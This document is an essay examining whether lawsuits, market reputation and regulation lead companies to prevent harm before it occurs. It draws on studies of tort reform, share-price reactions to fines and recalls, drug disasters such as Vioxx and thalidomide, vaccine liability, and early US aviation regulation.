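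Polinsky and Shavell's argument supports liability for harm to third parties, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill or families living near a chemical plant that explodes. Products that sell in small numbers also attract less attention from journalists and regulators. Both points apply to a pedestrian hit by one of the first driverless cars, although a new technology may attract plenty of attention even when few people use it.

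### When limits on lawsuits save lives

Lawsuits can also make people less safe. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd studied accidental deaths in US states between 1981 and 2000, excluding car crashes. Several limits on lawsuits, including caps on damages for pain and suffering, were associated with fewer deaths, together an estimated 24,000 fewer over the period. They argued that liability raises the price of goods and services that protect people, such as medicines and safety equipment, so people buy less of them.

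*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) found another way that limiting lawsuits might save lives. Under joint and several liability, a victim harmed by several parties can collect the full damages from any one of them. For example, someone might fall on an icy staircase because a rich company didn't repair the handrail and a small contractor didn't clear the ice. If the victim can collect everything from the company, the contractor has little reason to clear the ice. Many states therefore changed the rule so that a party can owe the full damages only if it bears a minimum share of the blame, commonly half.

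After these reforms, accidental deaths other than car crashes and drug overdoses fell by 2.8%. Nationwide, that would mean about 1,400 fewer deaths a year. The fall was clearest among children under about five and people over 65, and it grew the longer a reform had been in place. Deaths from car crashes and overdoses, which Carvell and colleagues did not expect the reforms to affect, did not change significantly. The other accidental deaths did not fall significantly in the two years before a reform, which makes it less likely that they were already falling for some other reason.

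A different reform had the opposite effect. Some states reduced the damages a defendant owed by whatever insurers had already paid the victim, and accidental deaths rose enough to cancel most of the gain. Rubin and Shepherd also found more deaths after this reform, which is some of the more consistent evidence that people take less care when they expect to pay less in damages.

However, the two teams disagreed about joint and several liability. Rubin and Shepherd found no significant effect from changing it. Carvell and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to their own decisions to treat drug overdoses separately and allow each state its own trend. Those decisions were reasonable, but their result is less secure because it depends on them.

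If Carvell and colleagues are right, how courts divide damages can matter as much as their size. A driverless taxi accident could involve a carmaker, a software supplier and a taxi operator. A rule that lets the victim collect everything from the richest company would give that company a strong reason to be careful but might give the others too little reason.

### From doctors and drivers to companies

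Doctors are a poor test of deterrence because they rarely pay for their own mistakes. As Engstrom noted on Jotwell, only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims brings no payment. When a claim is paid, insurance usually covers it, and doctors' premiums seldom depend on their own records. Drivers are a poor test too, because they are usually insured and the risk of dying in a crash already gives them a stronger reason to avoid one than any lawsuit does.

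Deterrence seems to depend heavily on the likelihood of having to pay. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe a laboratory experiment in which students could claim damages from other players who harmed them. Cooperation broke down over time when damages only equalled the harm, but held up better when claims were likely enough or damages were three times the harm. A company that sells a defective product to thousands of people is more likely than a careless doctor to face a claim from at least one of them, and its lawyers can estimate the cost in advance. Companies may therefore respond more strongly to liability than the malpractice studies suggest.

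Firms facing more liability may also respond to the wrong risks. One study found that doctors in Texas knew the law less well than doctors in Denmark but feared liability much more, and ordered more unnecessary care because of that fear. Such mistakes are more likely with a new technology, because courts have not yet decided who is liable for what.

Company directors resemble the people who decide whether to launch a new technology more than doctors do. Many directors have insurance against shareholder lawsuits. Van Rooij and Brownlee's one clear finding of deterrence rests on seven studies that linked this insurance to riskier or worse decisions, which insurers apparently did little to prevent. For example, companies whose directors had insurance were more likely to overpay when buying other firms and to publish earnings figures that they later had to correct.

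This evidence is less decisive than it seems. One of the seven studies examined 72 companies that went public between 1992 and 1996, and found that the more insurance their directors had, the worse the shares tended to perform over the next three years. The researchers inferred that managers had taken advantage of investors by selling overvalued shares. But managers planning to do this would have had good reason to buy more insurance first, so the insurance may not have caused the behaviour. These lawsuits also concern investors' money, and directors who are careful with that may still take risks with public safety.

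Doctors and drivers usually aren't racing to beat a competitor. A doctor who orders an extra test to avoid a lawsuit gives up little and may earn a fee for it, whereas a company that delays a launch may lose the market to a rival.

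## When do markets punish an unsafe firm?

Economists estimate reputational losses with event studies, which compare how a company's share price moved when bad news came out with how it would probably have moved otherwise. They have done this for frauds, air crashes, pollution and product recalls.

### Separating lost trust from fines

Researchers use about a year of daily prices to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return on the day of the news is then

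AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

where R is the return on the company's shares, Rₘ is the return on the whole market, β is how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and α is their usual daily drift.

Suppose a company worth $10bn has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. On the day a regulator fines it $40m for misleading customers, the market rises by 1% and the company's shares fall by 2%. The shares would normally have risen by 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3.2%, a loss of $320m. Subtracting the $40m fine leaves an estimated reputational loss of $280m.

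That remainder can include losses that have nothing to do with trust. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that US companies that had falsified their accounts lost 38% of their market value on average when the news came out. For a company worth $1bn, that is $380m. About $93m of this corrects a share price that the false accounts had inflated, and about $33m reflects the fines and settlements that investors expected. The remaining $253m is lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. Counting the correction as lost reputation would overstate the reputational loss by more than a third.

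Market reactions are also hard to measure in the United States because news of an investigation, the charges, the penalty and the private lawsuits may come out over several years. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying Britain between 2001 and 2011, when regulators normally announced a case only once they had finished it and set the fine. Private suits by investors rarely followed. Of 341 announcements, the researchers kept 40 that concerned listed companies, had not leaked and did not coincide with other important news.

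### Who was harmed matters more than how badly

In 26 of the 40 British cases, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by mis-selling financial products. These companies' shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days and did not recover in the next ten. In the other 14 cases the victims were third parties, as when a bank failed to check for money laundering. Those companies' shares rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Reputational losses across all 40 cases were nearly nine times the fines, and were proportionally smaller for larger companies.

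There were only fourteen cases, and the figures are imprecise enough that the true average loss could plausibly be 1%. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and earlier American research had found the same pattern.

None of these companies had physically injured anyone. Pollution is a closer comparison. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) found that violations cost companies about as much in market value as in legal penalties, and concluded that the law disciplines polluters and reputation mostly does not. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. Shares fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation. The fall was larger when the eventual fine or damages award was larger, but did not depend on the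 kind of harm, so investors seem to have been predicting the fine.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated an earlier analysis and confirmed that polluters suffered no significant reputational loss. Wehrly had also worked on the original, so the replication was not fully independent. In more recent data, share prices fell by less after violations, and there was still no significant reputational loss. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value. If polluters suffer no reputational penalty and fines grow more slowly than the companies do, the total pressure on them falls.

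One remedy is to fine companies more when their misconduct does not damage their reputation. VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a summary of the British study for general readers, concludes that penalties should be much larger for wrongs against third parties.

### Why strangers need the law more than customers do

Polinsky and Shavell explain the pattern with a pizza parlour, which will lose business if its pizzas give customers food poisoning but will probably keep its customers if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Similarly, Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2bn to $23.6bn in the quarter after its tanker the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Some drivers may still have boycotted Exxon, since revenue also depends on the price of oil, but not enough to cause a visible fall.

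Liability makes up for this in two ways. It gives the parlour a reason to hire careful drivers, which its customers don't give it. It also raises the price of pizza from parlours whose drivers hit people, so customers buy less from them even if they never think about why it costs more. Customers who know about the risk of food poisoning already consider it when they choose where to eat, but they have no such reason to consider the risk to pedestrians. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers.

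The distinction between harm to customers and harm to strangers is less clear when the same fault threatens both. If an aircraft crashes into a house, passengers have good reason to avoid that model, so the manufacturer may lose sales even if everyone who died was on the ground. The market protects strangers least when customers can be sure of their own safety.

### When customers panic

Customers can punish a company quickly. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after contaminated products killed one person and made about sixty others ill. In 1982, seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5%. It was back to 24% by the end of the year, after the manufacturer introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons for free bottles.

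Audi's US sales fell by 69%, from 74,000 cars in 1985 to just under 23,000 in 1988, after reports that its cars suddenly accelerated by themselves. But the cars may not have had a mechanical fault, and a US government study attributed the acceleration to driver error. Buyers punished Audi because they believed its cars were unsafe.

Punishing companies over false rumours can weaken their incentive to be careful. Suppose a careless carmaker has a 10% chance of a scandal that costs $1bn, and a careful one has a 2% chance. Being careful then saves an expected $80m. If false rumours raised the careful company's chance to 8% while the careless one's stayed at 10%, being careful would save only $20m, even though both companies would strongly fear a scandal. The incentive to be careful depends on how much care reduces a company's risk of punishment.

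Polinsky and Shavell also list cases where a warning reduced sales. Cranberry sales dropped by two-thirds after news that some berries had been sprayed with a potentially toxic pesticide. Sales of the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road car, fell by 63% after the magazine *Consumer Reports* claimed it was unsafe to drive. Customers can also reward safety, for example by paying extra for a Volvo. So buyers sometimes react before a disaster, though they react much less to harms that are small, rare, hidden, hard to trace or years away.

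### What recalls cost shareholders

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied car and drug recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. Carmakers' shares lost about 0.81% around the announcement of a major recall. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that companies lost about twelve times a recall's direct costs in market value, and concluded that the losses after car recalls were large enough to deter manufacturers from selling dangerous products.

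Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) soon challenged the estimates, and Bromiley and Marcus (1989) disputed the conclusion about deterrence in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*. They examined 91 major car recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at in the previous year. Share prices initially fell by a similar amount, 0.64% over two days, but then rose by 1.11% on the sixth and seventh trading days after the announcement.

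Bromiley and Marcus thought this rebound cancelled most of the punishment, though they accepted that it might be an anomaly. Their data cannot show whether it was. The daily variation they report suggests that these shares would typically drift about 0.65% up or down over eleven days without any recall, so a lasting loss of 0.64% would be hard to detect.

Their comparison of different periods is more informative. The fall was statistically significant only in 1977–78, when the US car safety regulator was enforcing recalls vigorously. This may be partly because Chrysler was close to bankruptcy and Ford was receiving terrible publicity over the Pinto's fuel tank. But as with pollution, investors may have been reacting partly to what they expected the government to do.

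### Does a large penalty prevent harm?

A company deciding whether to sell a dangerous product does not yet know whether it will be caught. Bromiley and Marcus wrote its expected gain as

G = I − P(R) × C

where I is the extra profit from selling the defective product, P(R) is the probability of a recall, and C is what the recall would cost. They estimated I for 1.5 million cars with a defect like the Pinto's, in 1981 dollars:

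| | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved by not fixing the fuel tank | $16.5m | $34.5m |
| Profit from launching earlier | $12.4m | $20.1m |
| Cost of lawsuits | −$23.6m | −$33.6m |
| Gain if there is no recall | $5.3m | $21.0m |

On these figures, lawsuits alone would not have made the defect unprofitable. This conclusion is not very secure, however, because the low estimate combines small gains with small legal costs. If the gains were small and the legal costs high, the $5.3m profit would become a $4.7m loss.

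Bromiley and Marcus then added the risk of a recall. If a recall cost only its direct expenses and lost sales, a probability of about 15% would be enough to make selling the defective car unprofitable. If it cost Ford 0.64% of its market value, about $27m, the probability would have to be 20% on the low estimate and 79% on the high one. Between 1981 and 1987, only seven of the regulator's 29 recall requests led to any recall, and many defects probably never prompted a request. But 0.64% was the average loss for all major recalls, which for Ford included any recall of more than 20,000 cars. Investors would probably have reacted more strongly to a recall of 1.5 million, so the calculation may understate how much the market discouraged selling the defective car.

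Managers also have to notice the punishment. Share prices rose around the time of roughly 40% of the recalls, and on 64% of the announcement days the *Wall Street Journal* carried other news about the same company. A researcher can find a small average fall across 91 recalls, but an engineer or product manager who sees only a few may conclude that investors don't care. One Ford finance officer noted that the company's shares fell on the day a court acquitted it in a Pinto trial.

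There is better evidence that companies change after they are punished. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, studied 27 carmakers between 1995 and 2011. Larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and fewer recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. These carmakers were learning from known defects, so the study does not show whether fear of a first recall had made any of them careful.

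Companies may also try to repair their reputation without fixing the problem. Jonathan Karpoff wrote in a 2012 survey of the field that, apart from anecdotes, nobody knew whether firms reinvested in their reputations after damaging them. *Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) tested this using data breaches and about 2,700 other damaging events, such as reports of regulatory violations. Companies lost 1% to 1.5% of their share value around the news, and their valuations stayed lower for up to five years.

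After a data breach, companies seemed to invest more in computer security, but they also gave between $700,000 and $1.49m more to charity each year, and their political action committees gave more to politicians. Wages rose only when the breach had exposed employees' records, and companies with large government contracts increased their political donations the most. The companies seem to have spent money on the people whose goodwill they needed, which makes business sense but may do nothing for an injured person with no ties to the company.

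The best indication that reputation prevents harm comes from an economic model. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic (2021) estimated that reputation makes up 8.3% of a company's value. In the data behind the model, the longer a company goes without a recall, the less likely it is to have one. Jovanovic argues that a company builds up its reputation over that time and works harder to protect it. The same pattern could arise if some companies had always been more careful, because they would go longest without a recall.

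Even if Jovanovic is right, reputation alone is not enough, because social welfare in the model is only 26% of what it could be. Jovanovic proposes closing the gap with a tax on recalls and a steady subsidy. The explanation also implies that a new company, with little reputation to lose, will take the least care when its customers know least about its product.

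## Did drug makers act on dangers before patients were harmed?

Until 1938, a US company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. A company that harmed patients could still lose customers, and from 1916 courts increasingly let injured people sue manufacturers they had never dealt with directly. If those threats had been enough, companies would have tested their medicines even though no law required it.

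### What companies tested when they had a choice

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that other firms sold as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance, but did not test whether it was safe to drink. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

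FDA inspectors tracked down most of the remaining bottles, but the agency had no power to seize a medicine just because it was dangerous. It could act only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't. The company's owner denied any responsibility, and the company paid a fine of about $26,000. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

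Testing the mixture on a few animals would have cost Massengill almost nothing compared with the lawsuits and disgrace that a mass poisoning could bring. But the company seems never to have suspected that its solvent was poisonous, although researchers had already published evidence that it was. Fear of lawsuits cannot lead a company to guard against a danger that nobody there has thought of.

Thalidomide was a similar failure on a much larger scale. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative in 1957 and advertised it as exceptionally safe, without having tested it on pregnant animals. Around 10,000 babies worldwide whose mothers took it during pregnancy were born with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs. Grünenthal stopped selling the drug in November 1961, when doctors linked it to the malformations, but it had received reports of nerve damage in adults well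 before then.

In September 1960, the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. After reading a British report of nerve damage, she also asked whether the drug might harm a foetus. While Merrell waited for approval, it gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, which the law then allowed. At least 17 babies affected by the drug were born in the United States.

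West Germany had several thousand affected babies, with only about a quarter as many births a year as the United States. If Merrell had begun selling thalidomide widely in early 1961, the American total would probably have reached thousands too, depending on how quickly doctors began prescribing it. American companies already faced lawsuits over harmful drugs, but it was the FDA that kept thalidomide off the market.

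Kelsey first turned down thalidomide because Merrell had not shown that the drug was safe. She did not yet know that it caused malformations. Requiring proof of safety before sale can therefore protect people from dangers that neither the company nor the regulator has identified.

### What Merck knew about Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach bleeding, and Vioxx was meant to relieve arthritis pain with less of that risk. Merck's scientists had discussed before the launch whether it might cause more heart problems than older drugs, according to emails that later became public. Evidence that it did came from several trials:

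| Trial and outcome | When Merck had the result | On Vioxx | On the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attacks among 8,076 arthritis patients | March 2000 | 20 | 4 (naproxen) |
| Deaths among 2,147 patients in two Alzheimer's trials | April 2001 | 34 | 12 (placebo) |
| Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems among 2,586 patients who had had bowel polyps | September 2004 | 46 | 26 (placebo) |

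The groups in each trial were about the same size. Merck said the first result arose because naproxen had protected patients' hearts. This was possible because the trial had no placebo group, but naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The medical journal article on the trial also left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. Merck said those three had happened after the cut-off date for counting them.

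The Alzheimer's trials did compare Vioxx with a placebo. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal reported in 2008 that Merck's analysis showed almost three times as many deaths on Vioxx as on the placebo, and that the company had not promptly given this analysis to the FDA. They had examined Merck's internal documents as consultants to patients' lawyers.

In May 2001 Merck issued a press release about Vioxx's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", a claim that the FDA called "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter that September. Merck's sales representatives carried a card to use with doctors, which suggested that patients on Vioxx were much less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on older painkillers. The card used earlier studies and left out the naproxen trial. Merck did not add that trial's heart results to the drug's label until April 2002, two years after learning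 of them.

Companies have a strong financial reason to resist adverse label changes. *Unpacking the Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events*, a study of drug relabelling, estimates that such a change costs a company between $569m and $882m in market value on average. Only $186m of this comes from lower sales of the drug itself. The New York Times later reported that Merck had also planned a trial in 2002 to measure the risk to the heart, but cancelled it shortly before it was due to start.

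Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, about a week after learning the results of the polyp trial. The company said it could probably have kept selling the drug with a new warning, and FDA advisers later voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market. Merck did more than the regulator required. Expected lawsuits may have influenced the decision, because once the trial had shown a clear risk compared with a placebo, it would have been much harder to defend continued sales if patients then had heart attacks.

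By then Vioxx had done enormous harm. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because they applied the increases in risk seen in trials to the number of people who took the drug, but even a much lower figure would make Vioxx one of the worst drug disasters in history.

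In 2005 a Texas jury awarded more than $250m to the widow of a man who had taken Vioxx. A state cap on punitive damages limited her to $26m at most, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85bn to settle claims from Vioxx users who had had heart attacks or strokes.

When Merck saw the naproxen results in March 2000, the $4.85bn settlement payment was more than seven years away. At 10% interest, it was worth about $2.3bn at that time, less than the $2.5bn of Vioxx that Merck sold in 2003 alone. Merck also had to pay its lawyers and a later $950m penalty for its marketing, and it could not have known that the settlement would be so small. But a company that expected to pay this much so many years later would have had a weak financial reason to stop selling the drug.

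Merck's market value fell by about $27bn on the day of the withdrawal, several times the eventual settlement. The prospect of such a loss should make a company careful before it launches a drug, but once the drug is on sale, it also gives the company a reason not to look too closely for dangers that would force a withdrawal. There is little sign that the threat of lawsuits made Merck more cautious between 2000 and 2004, when caution would have saved the most lives.

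Five months after Merck's withdrawal, Biogen Idec and Elan acted much faster than Merck had. They suspended sales of Tysabri, a new drug for multiple sclerosis, after learning of two cases of a rare brain infection, one of them fatal, among patients in trials. Doctors then re-examined about 3,000 trial patients, and the drug returned to the market in 2006 with strict controls. The companies may have learned from Merck's experience, but a rare brain infection is also much harder to attribute to other causes than a heart attack.

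### Did a guilty plea restrain Purdue?

Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, in 1996. In 2007 an affiliated company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the drug's risk of addiction and abuse. The company and three executives agreed to pay about $635m. Purdue's conduct after 2007 is therefore a test of whether punishment makes a company more careful.

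In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to further crimes, committed from 2007, the year of its first guilty plea, to 2017. It admitted paying doctors to encourage them to prescribe its opioids. It also admitted telling the US Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme against illegal diversion of its drugs, while it continued to market them to more than 100 prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of diversion.

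Purdue's owners responded to the threat of lawsuits by protecting their money. The US Supreme Court recounted in 2024 that members of the Sackler family withdrew about $11bn from the company, roughly three-quarters of its assets, over the decade after the 2007 plea. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. A company with fewer assets has less to lose from a lawsuit, so the family's fear of liability may have weakened the company's reason to be careful.

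Purdue also introduced a version of OxyContin in 2010 that was harder to crush for snorting or injecting. This made the pill safer but also helped Purdue keep cheaper copies of the old pill off the market. Many people who had misused OxyContin switched to heroin, and economists who studied the change found that total overdose deaths did not fall.

Purdue is an extreme case because it belonged to one family and had no public shareholders who might have sold their shares or demanded new managers. But it is a clear example of a firm that paid a large penalty and then committed similar offences.

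### When fear drove companies out

Fear of lawsuits has affected drug makers most clearly by leading them to raise prices or stop selling a product. The DPT vaccine protects children against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. In the early 1980s, many parents came to believe that the pertussis part had caused brain damage. The vaccine stayed essentially the same, but Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, found that lawsuits against its manufacturers rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87.

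The price of the DPT vaccine did not reflect its dangers before patients were harmed. In 1975 a dose cost 76 cents, compared with 74 cents for a similar vaccine without the pertussis part. The prices stayed close until 1982, then moved far apart. Manning attributed up to 90% of the DPT vaccine's price to liability. Several manufacturers stopped selling it, and by the end of 1984 US health officials were advising doctors to postpone some doses because of shortages. Cheffers recounts in a law journal article that one remaining manufacturer put its potential liability at 200 times its annual vaccine sales.

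The lawsuits may also have punished companies for harm the vaccine did not cause. Severe reactions were possible, but researchers later tested 14 people whose brain damage had been blamed on the vaccine and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy.

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. Since 1988, people who believe that a covered vaccine injured them have had to apply to a compensation programme before they can sue the manufacturer. A tax on vaccines pays for the awards. Applicants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the programme presumes that the vaccine caused certain injuries if they appear within a set time. By 2009 it had paid about $2.4bn on 2,355 successful claims.

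*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) reports that the price of the DPT vaccine, excluding the tax, fell by 34% between 1988 and 1995. Prices of other vaccines that had attracted many lawsuits also fell, while prices of two that had attracted few stayed level or rose. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the president of the manufacturer Lederle attributed the company's price cuts to the fall in lawsuits and the new programme.

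Removing most of the liability did not noticeably make vaccines more dangerous. Philipson and colleagues compared reports of adverse reactions and found that vaccines introduced after the programme began were no less safe than older ones. This evidence is limited because anyone could report a reaction, whether or not the vaccine had caused it, and because the reporting system started only in 1990, leaving no earlier period to compare. A safer pertussis vaccine also replaced the old one for American infants in the 1990s, after most of the threat of lawsuits had gone. The lawsuits may have encouraged some of the research behind it, although Japan had been using vaccines of this type since 1981.

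Merrell, the company that had tried to sell thalidomide in the United States, also made Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Parents sued, blaming Bendectin for birth defects, and in 1983 the company stopped making it, citing the cost of lawsuits and insurance. Merrell won most of the cases, and large studies found no good evidence that the drug caused birth defects. After the withdrawal, birth defects did not become noticeably rarer, but more pregnant women went to hospital with severe vomiting. In 2013 the FDA approved a drug with the same two active ingredients. Fear of lawsuits clearly led Merrell to go further than the regulator required, but withdrawing Bendectin probably protected nobody.

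A supplier can also leave a market because of someone else's product. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of a type of jaw implant, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer chemical company that had supplied a material used in them. DuPont had not designed the implants, and suppliers like it had always told implant makers that the makers were responsible for testing. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to customers that the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with implant makers had led it to change its supply policy.

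Other large suppliers also withdrew, and Galasso and Luo found that the steep fall in innovation extended across many kinds of implant. The suppliers' own invention of new polymers did not fall significantly. Implants were a small market for DuPont and carried a large legal risk, so it could leave easily, but the loss could be serious for patients who needed a new heart valve or pacemaker. In 1998 Congress gave suppliers of implant materials special protection from lawsuits.

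### Liability can also encourage invention

Companies facing liability sometimes stay in the market. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* describes Viscusi's research with Michael Moore on large US firms. When liability costs were low or moderate, higher costs went with more spending on research into new products, but when costs were very high, the relationship reversed. Viscusi cautions that it is hard to tell cause from effect.

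Doctors' liability for malpractice may encourage device makers to invent safer equipment. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) describes a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that medical device patents fell by 14% when states limited malpractice damages. The fall was especially clear in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics. Doctors who worry less about being sued may be less willing to pay for devices that prevent mistakes. The fall in patents is some of the better evidence that liability encourages companies to improve safety before patients are harmed, though a patent is only an early step towards a device that protects anyone.

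Fear of blame can also lead a company to choose a familiar danger over a smaller, less certain one. Viscusi asked state judges to choose between two drugs on behalf of a pharmaceutical company. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The new one probably killed one in 150,000, but the true risk could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on the best estimate, 57% of the judges chose the old one. They explained that a company gets less blame for a well-known risk than for a new one. A company that expects judges to think this way has a reason to keep selling the more dangerous drug.

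### When suing the drug maker protects the doctor

A national drug maker is unlikely to change its warnings because one state changes its law, but doctors in that state may change what they prescribe. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) compared changes in prescribing of 1,227 drugs between 1997 and 2007 in US states that changed their liability laws with changes elsewhere in the country. During that time, six states capped punitive damages in product liability cases and two removed such caps. Eight states capped the pain and suffering damages that patients could win from doctors.

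Exposing drug makers to uncapped punitive damages raised prescriptions by more than 20% where doctors' own liability was uncapped, even though liability usually makes a risky product more expensive, which would tend to reduce prescriptions. Where the law capped doctors' liability, the effect was not statistically significant, although the version of the paper published in 2020 describes a decrease.

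Helland and colleagues attribute the increase to how patients win these cases. Drug makers are liable mainly for failing to warn doctors about side effects, so a patient's lawyer needs the doctor to testify that the warning was inadequate. If the company might owe huge punitive damages, the lawyer may let the doctor pay little or nothing in exchange for testifying. Doctors then have less to fear from prescribing a risky drug. Consistent with this explanation, when states capped punitive damages against companies, doctors paid 13% to 14% more in cases about medication errors, but no more in other malpractice cases.

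The effect is surprisingly large, since juries awarded punitive damages in only 4% of the 665 drug trials in the study's legal data, and few states changed their laws. The study counted prescriptions, not injuries, and some of the extra drugs probably helped patients. It shows that greater liability for a manufacturer can make someone else less careful. But because companies sell the same drugs in every state, it cannot show whether nationwide liability makes the manufacturers themselves more careful.

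### How far does regulation hide the effect of liability?

Liability could strongly influence drug makers, but FDA requirements could hide its effect. Suppose fear of lawsuits alone would lead a company to test a drug on 1,000 patients, but the FDA requires 3,000. If a new law halved the company's liability, the company might want to test on only 500, but it would still have to test on 3,000. A researcher studying the law would find that liability had no effect on safety. If the FDA required only 300, the same law might reduce testing from 1,000 patients to 500.

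Philipson and colleagues generalize this argument, claiming that when the FDA's requirements are strict enough, liability only raises prices. This may explain why vaccines apparently became no less safe after 1988. It also means that we can learn little from the vaccine evidence about products that don't need approval. Massengill's poisonous mixture is a better guide to those, although it is only one case.

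Regulation can also make it hard to tell how much market discipline contributed to a company's caution. In 1999 Wyeth withdrew its vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, after health officials linked it to a dangerous bowel blockage in infants. Merck and GlaxoSmithKline then each tested a new rotavirus vaccine in a trial of more than 60,000 infants before selling it in the United States. Both companies were checking for a danger that a rival's product had revealed, but regulators also wanted trials large enough to detect it.

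The effect of lawsuits is easier to separate from the effect of regulation once a drug is on sale. Even large trials before approval usually involve only a few thousand patients, so they can miss rare or slow dangers. Until 2007 the FDA generally could not order a company to change the label of an approved drug or run a new trial of it. Merck therefore had considerable freedom in how it investigated and described the risks of Vioxx. If fear of lawsuits strongly pushed companies to act safely, its effect should have been visible in how Merck handled those risks.

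Lawsuits can work alongside FDA regulation, and the agency's records can even help patients' lawyers find cases. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of certain medical devices report many injuries and malfunctions in summaries that it did not publish. Companies filed about 5.8 million reports this way. Galasso and Luo found that companies were more likely to face large groups of lawsuits when more reports about their devices were public, but that hidden reports did not increase the likelihood. Companies therefore have less to fear from the courts when their products' failures stay out of public view.

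## What made new aviation companies safe?

In 1922 anyone in the United States could buy an old army plane for a few hundred dollars and sell rides in it. As with medicines before 1938, no law required the seller to show that the product was safe. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's trade body, counted about 1,200 civilian planes that year. According to TIME's *Dangerous Gypsies*, established companies with experienced pilots and regular inspections operated half of them and had 12 accidents, while travelling pilots, who often neglected repairs, had 122.

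The trade body represented the established companies, and travelling pilots also performed dangerous stunts. But the gap is so large that the established companies very probably took more care, although no aviation law required it. They also had more to lose, since they had enough money to pay for the damage they did.

### Why early aviation companies asked for rules

Being careful did not win these companies the public's trust, because people assumed that every plane was airworthy and every pilot skilled. Crashes by careless pilots could therefore frighten customers away from every company. Engineers had drawn up a voluntary safety code by 1925, but nobody could force travelling pilots to follow it, so the trade body asked Congress to regulate the industry.

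Companies also had commercial reasons to want a federal law. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* lists the early airlines' problems as a sceptical public, inadequate aircraft, a lack of airports and no liability insurance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2012), which now regulates US aviation, says industry leaders believed that aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. Safety rules would also remove some cheap competitors.

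Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation. Downs thinks this is not quite accurate, and people in the industry disagreed about how strict the rules should be. In December 1925, Aviation Week (1925), then called *Aviation*, reminded manufacturers and operators that it had warned them about strict regulation.

Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. The first rules required licences for pilots, mechanics and aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. *Aircraft Insurance* (Sweeney, 1928) reported that a market for aviation insurance, which had barely existed in 1919, had now developed. The Act may have helped that market develop, but flying had been growing quickly since 1925, before the rules took effect.

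The industry supported rules when they helped sales. By 1929 airlines expected the government to control their fares too, and some thought accepting this early would give the industry a "good face" with the public, according to TIME's *Flights & Flyers* (1929). But when planes later became hard to sell, manufacturers asked the government to let students begin flying lessons without a permit or medical examination, TIME's *The Industry* reported.

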